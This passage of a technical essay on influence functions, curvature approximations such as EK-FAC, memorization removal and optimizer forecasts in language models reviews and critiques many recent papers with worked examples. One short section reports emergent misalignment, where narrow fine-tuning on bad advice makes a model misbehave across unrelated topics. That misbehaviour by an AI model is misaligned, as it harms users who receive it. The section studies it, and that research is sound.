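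Grosse and colleagues' map also leaves out attention. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, a later paper on fine-tuned models, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included attention when they analyzed a small language model with about 1.6 million weights in its MLP and attention layers. They report that attention held 25% of those weights but contributed only 14.5% of the influence. But the 14.5% seems to be the relative drop in the correlation between EK-FAC's scores and those of a slower reference method, which fell from 0.612 to 0.523 when they left attention out. The result therefore shows that MLP weights alone give a usable ranking, but not how much influence passes through attention.

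*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) compares layers by how well their influence scores identify mislabelled training examples. Early and middle attention layers worked best on most tasks, although later ones worked best for one of the smaller models. On a Llama model, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random. These results neither confirm nor contradict Grosse and colleagues' map, because a layer can help detect wrong labels without carrying most of the influence on a particular answer.

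### How accurate is EK-FAC?

Checking an influence score directly takes a lot of compute because the model must be trained again without the example. The outcome can also vary between training runs by more than the effect of one example. Grosse and colleagues therefore compared EK-FAC with the solution to the local problem it approximates. EK-FAC agreed with that solution better than the product of raw gradients did, both on small networks and on the language model with 810 million weights. For the language model, the texts EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by raw gradients had no noticeable connection to it.

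Bao and colleagues used conjugate gradient, an iterative method of solving for the corrected gradient, as their reference. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the conjugate gradient scores, compared with 0.219 for raw gradients. This supports EK-FAC as an approximation of the correction, but it can't show that the correction predicts what retraining would do.

Researchers disagree about the value of EK-FAC's refitted eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues introduced the approximations one at a time in small networks that classify 8 by 8 pixel images of handwritten digits. Better approximations of the curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports that the refitted eigenvalues give better influence estimates than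 K-FAC's.

But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found no clear benefit from refitting and used plain K-FAC instead. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on the full data and the other on data without a particular property, such as reflexive pronouns or a specific fact. They checked whether only the first model had learned the property, then tested whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property.

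The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients before correcting them and scaled each one to the same length, which could hide errors in the eigenvalues. They also scored single sentences, in which correlations between tokens can build up less than in 512-token texts. Finding sentences with a chosen property also differs from predicting the effect of removing them, since a model can learn a grammatical rule from sentences that only resemble examples of it.

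*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) tested predictions of retraining more directly, by retraining GPT-2 on random subsets of a Wikipedia-based dataset and comparing the results with several methods' predictions. EK-FAC did best of the tested methods that could scale to billions of weights. The refitted eigenvalues therefore seem worth using for estimating influence, at least when the gradients are uncompressed.

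All of these tests concern which training examples matter, and a score can be accurate even if its division between layers is wrong. In the two-layer example, any error that added to one layer's contribution and subtracted the same amount from the other's would leave the total unchanged. Grosse and colleagues solved the local problem for their 810-million-weight model with many Adam steps, so they could have tested the division by comparing the resulting weight change with EK-FAC's shift layer by layer, but they reported accuracy only for the total scores. One could also repeat their layer analysis with a method that includes the missing links. Hong and colleagues mention one called ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and refines the answer iteratively.

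### What survives fine-tuning

Most people use language models that have been fine-tuned after pretraining. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so their layer map shows which training texts made a response possible, but not why a fine-tuned assistant gave it. Bao and colleagues extended the method by adding a second curvature correction for fine-tuning.

They assume that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss $L_{\text{ft}}$ plus a penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w-w_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. If an extra pretraining example shifts the pretrained weights by $\Delta w_{\text{pt}}$, differentiating the condition for a minimum shows how much of the shift remains:

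$$\Delta w_{\text{ft}} \approx \alpha\left(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\right)^{-1}\Delta w_{\text{pt}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 100 keeps about 1% of the shift, while a direction with a curvature of 1 keeps half. Fine-tuning therefore overwrites the pretraining example's effect where the new task is sensitive to the weights and preserves it where the task is not. The full influence score contains both inverses:

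$$q^{\top}\left(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I\right)^{-1}\left(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I\right)^{-1}g_m$$

up to sign and a constant factor.

Fine-tuning can greatly change where a pretraining example's effect lies. In the earlier calculation, the pretraining shift was (0.099, 0.5), with 4% of its squared length in the first direction. If the fine-tuning loss has no curvature in the first direction and a curvature of 100 in the second, the shift that remains after fine-tuning is about (0.099, 0.005). More than 99% of its squared length is now in the first direction, even though fine-tuning did not move the weights in that direction.

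Bao and colleagues had to justify adding this penalty afterwards, because the models they studied were not trained with it. They found that fine-tuning had changed the weights of two public models by no more than 8% of the norm of the pretrained weights. Such a small change makes a local approximation more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights are a minimum of the penalized loss. The weights may have stayed close to their pretrained values only because fine-tuning was short.

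Bao and colleagues then tested whether the method could find sentences stating a fact that the fine-tuned model BLOOMZ-560m was asked about. With little damping, the two-stage correction found them more often than a single correction or raw gradients did. With the highest damping they tried, the three methods performed almost equally, just as the first direction's share returned to its raw value in the earlier example. So if a study of where a network learns uses EK-FAC but doesn't report the damping, its results could be close to a raw gradient map.

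Even when an influential text is on the same topic as the question, the model may not have learned its answer from that text. When Bao and colleagues asked a model with about three billion weights where fortune cookies came from, it answered China. The Wikipedia article ranked most influential said that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar biscuit from nineteenth-century Kyoto.

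### Storing the corrected gradients

Researchers would like to store each training example's gradient so they can compare it with new queries, but a single gradient for a model with 32 billion weights takes 62 gigabytes. Heo and colleagues reduce this to about 116 kilobytes, and what they chose to keep gives another view of where influence lies.

They first split the inverse curvature equally between the two gradients. With $P = (G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$, an influence score is, apart from its sign, the dot product of $Pq$ and $Pg_m$. For the gradient (10, 1) with damping of 1, $Pg_m$ is about (0.995, 0.707), and the first direction contains 66% of its squared length. The first direction's share of the influence was also 66% when the readout's gradient was also (10, 1).

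An inverse curvature gives more weight to flat directions, so one might expect these to be the ones to keep. Heo and colleagues instead begin with the steepest EK-FAC directions in each weight matrix. Gradients are usually larger in steep directions, and this more than makes up for their smaller weight. If a direction has curvature $h$, a typical gradient's squared size after this treatment is

$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda}$$

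With damping of 1, this is 0.99 for a curvature of 100, 0.5 for a curvature of 1, and 0.01 for a curvature of 0.01. Directions with curvature far below the damping therefore contribute little to a typical influence score, even though a particular example's shift may lie mostly along them.

Heo and colleagues then use the training gradients to choose new axes within the directions they kept. On a seven-billion-weight model, the new axes reproduced EK-FAC's rankings better than the original axes did with the same storage. EK-FAC's directions are therefore not the most compact description of real gradients, and a finding that a concept lies along one of them may partly reflect EK-FAC's approximation.

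Finally, they store only the sign of each coordinate and the average size of the coordinates in each weight matrix. The scores are still sums over weight matrices, so one could use them to compare layers. But they can't show where an example's gradient is concentrated within a matrix, because every stored coordinate in that matrix has the same size.

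## Memorised text and shared skills in the curvature spectrum

Influence functions use curvature to correct a gradient. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to split the weights of trained models into components. When they removed the low-curvature components, a language model no longer reproduced most of its memorised text but kept almost all of its logical reasoning. If memorised text lies in those components, dividing a gradient by curvature would enlarge them, and the resulting update could look more like memorisation than the raw gradient does.

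Large models memorise a great deal. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a paper from the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a prompt of a few words.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Merullo and colleagues measured curvature with K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that EK-FAC refines. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through each language model and collected statistics for its MLP matrices. For each matrix, K-FAC gives a set of input patterns $p_a$ with eigenvalues $\mu_a$ and a set of output patterns $r_b$ with eigenvalues $\nu_b$. The weight matrix is a sum over all pairs of patterns:

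$$W = \sum_{a,b} c_{ab}\, p_a r_b^{\top}, \qquad c_{ab} = p_a^{\top} W r_b$$

Each pair is one component of the matrix. When the input contains pattern $a$, the component adds pattern $b$ to the output with strength $c_{ab}$. K-FAC estimates the curvature along the component as $\mu_a\nu_b$.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps them from the highest down until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, and sets $c_{ab}$ to zero for the rest. Suppose the input eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and the output eigenvalues are 4 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, and the first accounts for 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that component. The ranking doesn't depend on $c_{ab}$, so the edit can delete a component even if its strength is large.

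### Why a memory looks flat

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, meaning that a small disturbance raises it quickly. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that, as memorization begins in image generators, the training images a model copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't. These findings may seem to conflict with looking for memorized content in flat directions.

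The difference comes from averaging. If $F_i$ is the Fisher matrix for example $i$, the average curvature along a direction $v$ is

$$v^{\top}Fv = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v^{\top}F_i\,v$$

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 texts. All of them rely on one shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for every text. Each text also has its own memory direction, with a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the others. A memory direction therefore has a hundred times the shared direction's curvature for its own text, but its average over the sample is only 0.01, a hundredth of the shared direction's.

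Averaging curvature over many examples dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but "dilute" is more accurate because no example can contribute negative curvature to a Fisher matrix. The distinction matters because dilution affects anything that few of the sampled texts depend on, so a rare skill would look as flat as a memorized paragraph.

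Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorized text than for non-memorized text. Activations along the steepest tenth were 26% stronger for non-memorized text.

### What the edit removed

To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations. In the 7B model, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, with a threshold of 60%.

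They compared the edit with two alternatives. One, BalancedSubnet, is given a list of texts to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. The other removes each matrix's smallest singular values without using curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
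| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, small singular values removed | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, low curvature removed | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

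The quotations are the more important test because none of the methods used them in training or tuning. The curvature edit suppressed far more of them than BalancedSubnet did, at a similar cost in perplexity. (Its perplexity was lower than BalancedSubnet's in the 7B model but higher in the 1B model.)

In the 7B model, however, removing small singular values worked almost as well, which gives little reason to think curvature in particular matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular directions may happen to line up with the curvature directions, but they did not test this. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model.

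The curvature edit also had an advantage over the singular-value edit in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, 10% of which had random labels. The network could learn those labels only by memorizing them. The curvature edit cut the network's accuracy on the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the network then gave the true label for 66.5% of those photographs, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% after the singular-value edit. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2%.

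Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text. When they perturbed the position of the prompts, the edited 7B model's exact recitations doubled in average length, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the method still needs some examples of what to suppress.

### Arithmetic and facts

The edit affected some abilities much more than others. The scores for the 7B model were:

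| Test | Unedited | Low curvature removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Computer science questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Trivia with a source text (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

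In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. It recalled common relations, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%.

Merullo and colleagues arrange these abilities on a spectrum from memorization to reasoning, but their results don't show that the model memorized its arithmetic. They acknowledge that low-curvature components could also contain precise mechanisms that the model uses on few texts. Measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic could distinguish rarity from memorization. If the components used for addition then ranked higher, their earlier low curvature would have reflected the choice of text.

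### A follow-up with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent replication in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They used networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which removes K-FAC's errors within a layer. They trained their image classifiers with SGD and momentum, so the effect doesn't require Adam. The optimizer may still affect its strength, since Merullo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay generally made the separation sharper in their vision transformers.

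Bernstein and colleagues added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to a standard set of 50,000 photographs. When they kept only about 45 of the steepest directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

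The results also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When curvature was measured on correctly labelled photographs, keeping the steepest directions across the whole network favoured the true task over the wrong labels. When the sample included mislabelled photographs, this separation disappeared across the network as a whole, although some individual layers still showed it. This is a concern for language models, because nobody can remove every memorised passage from the text before measuring curvature.

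In small transformers that had memorized a set of regression problems, the edit improved performance on new problems only when applied to the MLP in the second of three blocks. It recovered about half of the performance that the model had lost through overfitting. Applying the edit elsewhere worsened performance on both old and new problems.

A linear model that they solve exactly suggests why useful abilities can disappear along with memories. Its inputs contain $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random noise with a variance of 1. Some training labels are wrong, and a model fitted to $n$ examples uses the barcodes to reproduce them. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

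$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 410 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcodes, the reduction is about a third of $\sigma^2$.

An edit based on curvature can't always separate informative features from barcodes. An informative feature stands out only if its variance is above $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, which is 1.5 in this example. Lower-variance features mix with the barcodes, so removing low-curvature directions deletes some of both. Arithmetic and rare facts in OLMo-2 may be such features.

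### What dividing by curvature would do

These results may affect how to interpret updates, though neither team tested this inference. If memories lie in low-curvature directions, dividing a gradient by curvature enlarges the part of the update in those directions and shrinks the part in directions that many examples share.

To see how large the effect could be, return to the 10,000 texts, with an average curvature of 1 in the shared direction and 0.01 in each memory direction. Suppose each text's gradient is 1 along the shared direction, with the same sign for every text, and 10 along its own memory direction. In the average gradient of 1,000 texts, the shared part is still 1, while each of the 1,000 memory parts is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The memory directions' combined location share is:

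| Treatment | One text | Average of 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw gradient) | 99% | 9% |
| Division by root curvature | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Division by curvature | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Division by curvature plus damping of 1 | 99.7% | 28% |

For one text, the raw gradient already lies mostly in the memory direction, so the correction changes little. Averaged over many texts, the raw gradient lies mostly in the shared direction, while the corrected gradient lies almost entirely in the memory directions. Heavy damping removes most of this difference.

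As with the influence functions discussed earlier, the raw gradient describes the start of the weights' adjustment and the corrected gradient describes its end. The corrected map may therefore be right about longer training, though not about a single training step. If training continued until the model had fitted all 1,000 texts, most of the weights' movement might be memorization.

Two other papers make the inference more plausible. *AI Engram* (2026) proves that deleting a memory trace from a layer is equivalent to one natural-gradient step on a loss for forgetting it, if K-FAC's assumptions hold and curvature is equal in all output directions. In this special case, dividing the gradient by curvature picks out the memory. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions so that the model keeps its other abilities. This suggests that specific content can be written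 into those directions, but it is not evidence that ordinary training writes it there.

Other evidence counts against a general version of the inference. Merullo and colleagues located memories in the weights of trained models, and the gradient of a memorised example may lie elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each image contributes to the curvature along each direction in the first layer's weights. This contribution is the average squared size of the image's gradient in that direction, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. Noise images contributed mainly to low-curvature directions, which fits the inference. But the ratio between the contributions of mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs was the same across the whole spectrum.

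On average, then, the gradients of mislabelled photographs were distributed across the curvature spectrum in the same way as those of other photographs, so dividing by curvature would shift both equally. Yet keeping only the highest-curvature directions in the same layer reduced accuracy on the wrong labels more than on the right ones. Curvature can therefore partly separate memories from shared skills in the weights even when it doesn't separate them in the gradients.

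The inference also doesn't directly apply to Adam. At best, Adam divides the gradient by something like the square root of the curvature, and it does this for individual weights instead of along K-FAC's directions. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) finds that Adam's updates can be far from the natural gradient and may behave more like sign descent.

### High-curvature directions linked to misbehaviour

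Some directions linked to broad misbehaviour are at the other end of the spectrum. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted eight shared directions from the weight changes of three such models. In the original model, these directions had a summed curvature 6.92 times that of eight random directions.

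Dividing by curvature would therefore shrink this part of an update relative to an equally long part in the random directions, by a factor of about seven if the curvature were equal within each set. A corrected map could then understate the part of the fine-tuning that affects behaviour on many topics, which is consistent with the inference.

The comparison gives only weak support, because random directions are an easy control to beat. Real updates tend to point along input patterns with large activations, and K-FAC assigns those patterns high curvature. Directions from almost any fine-tuning run, even one that only memorised text, might therefore have higher curvature than random ones. A better control would use eight directions from a run that only memorised text.

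The size of the ratio is also uncertain. Nadaf estimated curvature from squared gradients of a loss that compares a modified model's predictions with the original's. At the original weights, this loss is at its minimum, so its exact gradient is zero. A short distance away, the gradient is proportional to the curvature, so its square is proportional to the curvature squared. If the gradients were measured there, a ratio of 6.92 would mean that typical curvature was only about 2.6 times as high. Comparing the loss itself after equal steps along both sets of directions would avoid the problem.

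### How to test the inference

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a curvature correction makes updates look more like memorization. Passages that a model already recites are poor test material because their gradients are almost zero, as they were for the German articles that GRADIEND's models predicted confidently. A better test would fine-tune a model with AdamW on two kinds of new material: random strings, which it can only memorize, and examples of an invented rule, which it can apply to new cases.

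At each step, researchers would compute the raw gradient, the EK-FAC-corrected gradient at several levels of damping, and the actual optimizer step. They would compare how much of each vector lies in low-curvature directions for the strings and for the rule, using curvature measured on separate text. They would then apply only the high-curvature or only the low-curvature part of the total weight change to the original model. If the inference is right, the low-curvature part should produce most of the recitation, and the high-curvature part most of the ability to use the rule. The corrected gradient should exaggerate the low-curvature part.

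*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. It compares three optimizers for fine-tuning models on a mixture of clean and corrupted text. Muon began to memorize the corrupted text much earlier than the other two. Like an inverse-curvature correction, Muon can enlarge the update in directions where the gradient is small. But Muon doesn't measure curvature, and the paper attributes the early memorization to the high rank of its updates.

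## Forecasting the effects of training with different preconditioners

Another way to choose between these vectors is to use each one to forecast how training will change a concept readout, then train the model and compare. The comparison can show that a forecast was wrong, which makes it a stricter test than editing, since an edit can succeed along many different directions. Nobody appears to have run this test on the raw gradient, Adam's rescaled gradient and a curvature-corrected gradient together, but three papers from 2026 cover parts of it.

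### Three forecasts of one step

Let $q$ be the readout's gradient, $g$ the gradient of the training loss and $P$ a preconditioner. If training takes the step $-\eta Pg$, the readout changes to first order by

$$\Delta r \approx -\eta\, q^{\top}P\,g$$

There are three natural choices for $P$. The identity matrix gives SGD's step. A diagonal matrix whose entries are one over the square root of each weight's stored second moment gives Adam's step without momentum. The third choice is $(F+\alpha I)^{-1}$, the inverse of the Fisher matrix with damping $\alpha$, which EK-FAC approximates.

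In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the identity matrix as the preconditioner to forecast how learning one token changes the log-probability of another. They approximated this forecast without a backward pass and used the result to pick 5% of a set of mathematics problems for fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 63.6% accuracy after training on these problems and 61.0% after training on a random 5%. Llama 3.2 3B reached 31.3% and 29.5%, respectively. A forecast that ignores the optimizer can therefore be of some practical use.

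It can still be wrong about location. Take the two weights from the start, with training gradient (1.0, 0.01), root second moments (2.0, 0.01) and readout gradient (0.3, 0.2). Let the Fisher matrix be diagonal with entries 4 and 0.0001, and set the damping to 0.01. The last two rows use the steps we worked out earlier from the same weights' momentum and decay:

| Change in the readout, per unit of learning rate | From the first weight | From the second weight | Total |
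|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the identity | −0.300 | −0.002 | −0.302 |
| Forecast with Adam's second moments | −0.150 | −0.200 | −0.350 |
| Forecast with the damped inverse Fisher matrix | −0.075 | −0.198 | −0.273 |
| Adam's step, including momentum | +0.030 | −0.200 | −0.170 |
| AdamW's step, including weight decay | −0.120 | −0.200 | −0.320 |

All three forecasts correctly predict that the readout falls. The identity forecast's total happens to be closest to AdamW's, but it attributes 99% of the fall to the first weight, which contributed only 38%. The forecast with Adam's second moments attributes 43% to that weight, even though its total is less accurate. As with influence scores, an accurate total doesn't show that a forecast attributes learning to the right weights.

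The totals are also hard to compare directly, because a sensible learning rate for one preconditioner can be far too large for another. A fairer test would use each preconditioner to forecast the effects of many training sets, then check whether the forecasts rank those effects correctly.

### What a diagonal preconditioner cannot change

Ren and colleagues split their forecast into two paths. Learning a token changes both the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into word scores, and the layers before it. They state that both paths come from the model's structure and persist under common variants of the optimizer.

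For a diagonal preconditioner we can see why. Let $h$ be the last layer's activations and let $s = e_y - p$ be the target word's one-hot vector minus the predicted probabilities. With subscripts $u$ for the token being learned and $o$ for the token being observed, the output matrix contributes

$$\eta\,(s_o^{\top}s_u)(h_o^{\top}h_u) \qquad\text{or, with a diagonal } P,\qquad \eta\sum_{k,a}P_{ka}\,s_{o,k}s_{u,k}\,h_{o,a}h_{u,a}$$

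Each term still pairs a word $k$ with itself and an activation $a$ with itself. The preconditioner enlarges some terms and shrinks others, but it adds no new ones. The same holds for any weight, since the forecast is a sum of terms $P_iq_ig_i$. A weight's term is zero under both SGD and frozen Adam if either gradient is zero there, and otherwise it has the same sign under both.

The total can still change sign. Terms of +0.3 and −0.2 add up to +0.1, but multiplying the first by 0.5 and the second by 2 changes the total to −0.25. A layer could therefore raise the readout under SGD and lower it under Adam, even though each weight's contribution keeps the same sign.

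Preconditioning with the inverse Fisher matrix can move a weight whose gradient is zero, unless the matrix is diagonal. For the two linked weights used earlier to show what EK-FAC ignores, it turns the gradient (1, 0) into about (2.78, −2.22), so the second weight moves 80% as far as the first despite having zero gradient.

A raw gradient map and a map rescaled by Adam's second moments therefore contain the same candidate weights in a different order. Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly all the weights in a large language model have nonzero gradients, so this list rules out very few of them. The signs are more useful, because rescaling can't overturn a finding that depends only on which weights raise a readout and which lower it, though it can change a ranking of weights or layers by importance.

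Zero gradients do matter in LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. One of the two usually starts at zero, so the other has no gradient at first. All three preconditioners therefore give a forecast in which only the matrix that starts at zero changes. The other begins to change after the first step, which a map made at the start would miss.

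### What a frozen preconditioner leaves out

In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) use these forecasts to choose fine-tuning data. They estimate Adam's second moments in a short warm-up and then hold them fixed. They point out that this omits the history in Adam's momentum and the updating of its averages, so no fixed matrix can reproduce a full Adam run.

The history matters most in short runs. Over a long run, a gradient's contributions to successive steps add up to nearly one, so momentum mostly delays its effect. But on two of their four tasks, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned for only about 16 steps, on about 500 examples in batches of 32. If we set $\beta_1$ to 0.9, include Adam's correction for early steps and ignore changes in the second moment, the first batch's gradient gets a total weight of about 2.8 and the last batch's about 0.12, whereas a forecast without momentum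 gives every batch a weight of one.

Frozen second moments cause a different error. If a weight's gradients are four times smaller in fine-tuning than in the warm-up, the frozen divisor is four times too large, so the forecast of the weight's movement is four times too small. A new Adam run would adjust at once, because its early averages contain only the new gradients. An Adam run that carried over its averages from earlier training would take on the order of a thousand steps to adjust with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

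The claim that rescaling adds no new paths also depends on freezing, because momentum and weight decay can both move a weight whose current gradient is zero.

### Choosing data while limiting side effects

Jung and colleagues start with a few examples of a skill they want to teach, a large pool of cheaper training examples, and some reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. They first derive the best small update. It should lower the target loss as much as possible while keeping two quantities within limits, namely its length and the expected change in the model's predictions on the reference prompts. When both limits bind, the solution is proportional to

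$$-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g_T$$

where $g_T$ is the gradient on the target examples and $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the reference prompts. This resembles the influence-function correction, but the curvature comes from behaviour the researchers want to protect, so the update avoids weights on which that behaviour depends.

Next, they forecast the step that each example $i$ in the pool would cause, using either the identity or Adam's frozen second moments as $P$. They then look for $S$ examples whose combined step is close to the ideal update, measuring distance with $F+\alpha I$. An example's initial score is

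$$\frac{\eta}{S\mu}\,g_i^{\top}P\,g_T \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2S^2}\,g_i^{\top}P\,(F+\alpha I)\,P\,g_i$$

where $\mu$ scales the ideal update to fit the limits. The first term is the forecast benefit. The Fisher matrix has cancelled out of it, leaving only the optimizer's preconditioner, and appears only in the second term, which penalizes side effects.

They tested the method by fine-tuning OLMo-2 7B models with LoRA. The changes in score below are averages over three seeds, in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

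| Skill being taught | Random selection | SAFE-DRIFT | Reference behaviour | Random selection | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +13.6 | +13.2 | Stereotyped completions | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Medical questions | +3.3 | +1.5 | Truthful answers | −6.9 | −3.8 |
| Emotional support | +4.7 | +3.9 | Mathematics | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Following instructions | +3.5 | +4.1 | General knowledge | −0.8 | +0.5 |

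On medical questions, the method preserved truthfulness but lost more than half the gain in the target skill. The difference in stereotyped completions is smaller than the variation between seeds. On emotional support, the method improved the mathematics score, but changed it more than random selection did.

These results don't show which preconditioner forecasts best. Jung and colleagues write out the forecast for all three, but they never compare them like for like. They use the inverse Fisher matrix to define the update they want, and only the identity and Adam's second moments to forecast training. Of these two, the identity did better on medical questions and Adam's second moments did better on emotional support, though they show this only in graphs, without exact figures.

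They recommend the preconditioner that matches the optimizer used for fine-tuning. However, their standard recipe fine-tunes with Adam, so the forecast that gave the better result on medical questions was the mismatched one. Adam's forecast could still have been more accurate, because the comparison measures the outcome of a selection procedure, not forecast accuracy. The procedure also uses only 80 directions for these two tasks and discards any part of Adam's rescaled gradient outside them.

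Jung and colleagues checked one forecast directly by comparing their estimate of the side effects, $\Delta w^{\top}F\Delta w$, with the measured change in the model's predictions on reference data, expressed as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Across different settings of their method, all with Adam's preconditioner, the rank correlation was 0.967 on medical questions and 0.670 on emotional support. The estimate forecasts how much the predictions change, but not whether a given concept becomes stronger or weaker.

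The high correlation on medical questions is surprising because the changes there were too large for a local approximation. In one comparison the divergence was about 4. If that is in nats per token, fine-tuning cut the probability of tokens sampled from the original model to about a fiftieth, on a geometric average. The forecast can apparently rank settings well even when it cannot predict the size of the changes.

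The forecast did much worse at comparing ways of selecting data. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on the programming task with five models from two families. The forecast side effects of SAFE-DRIFT's selection were 5 to 12 times smaller than those of a random selection of the same size, but the measured side effects ranged from 13% smaller to 20% larger. One likely reason is that choosing examples with low forecasts favours those whose side effects the forecast underestimates.

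The length of training also matters. The forecast for the whole pool was within about 25% of the forecast for a random 15% of it, but the measured change was 1.3 to 2.9 times as large for the whole pool. We would expect this if the forecast uses the average gradient of the selected examples, since that average is about the same for a random sample as for the whole pool, regardless of the number of training steps.

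### How far Adam's step departs from the gradient

LeDoux (2026) measured the difference between gradient and step throughout training in *The Order Is The Message*. LeDoux trained the same two-layer transformer with AdamW four times on addition modulo 9,973, changing only the order of the 300,000 training pairs, which were about 0.3% of all possible pairs. LeDoux reports that Adam turned 95% to 99% of each update away from the raw gradient. A deflection of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of 0.05 if it means one minus the cosine, or about 0.22 if it means the share of squared length perpendicular to the gradient. In both cases, the raw gradient is a poor guide to the direction of a single step.

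The task probably makes the deflection larger. The embedding table has one row per number, and a batch of 256 pairs contains at most 512 of the 9,973 numbers, so at least 94% of the rows get no gradient from that batch. Momentum from recent batches still moves many of those rows. Most words are also missing from any one batch of text, but in a large language model the embedding table holds a much smaller share of the weights.

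LeDoux also compared the length of Adam's step with that of an SGD step at the same learning rate. The ratio varied widely between orderings. LeDoux interprets this as Adam amplifying the signal that a consistent order provides, but most of the variation disappears if we multiply each ratio by the average length of the raw gradient:

| Order of the examples | Adam's step relative to SGD's | Length of the raw gradient | Product |
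|---|---|---|---|
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 246 | 3.4 | about 850 |
| Sorted by remainder modulo 99 | 175 | 3.8 | about 660 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 101 | 6.1 | about 620 |
| Sorted by the answer | 58 | 11.2 | about 650 |

The product estimates the length of Adam's step per unit of learning rate. The estimate is rough because the gradient lengths come from sampled steps in the first 500 epochs, while the ratios may cover a longer period. Across the four runs, the product varies by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 4.2 for the ratios. So Adam took steps of similar length in all four, and the ratio was high mainly where the gradients were small.

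### Which vector points at the final weights?

To see which vector leads to the solution, LeDoux computes two cosines at each measured epoch:

$$\cos\left(-\nabla L,\; w_{\text{final}}-w\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\left(\Delta w,\; w_{\text{final}}-w\right)$$
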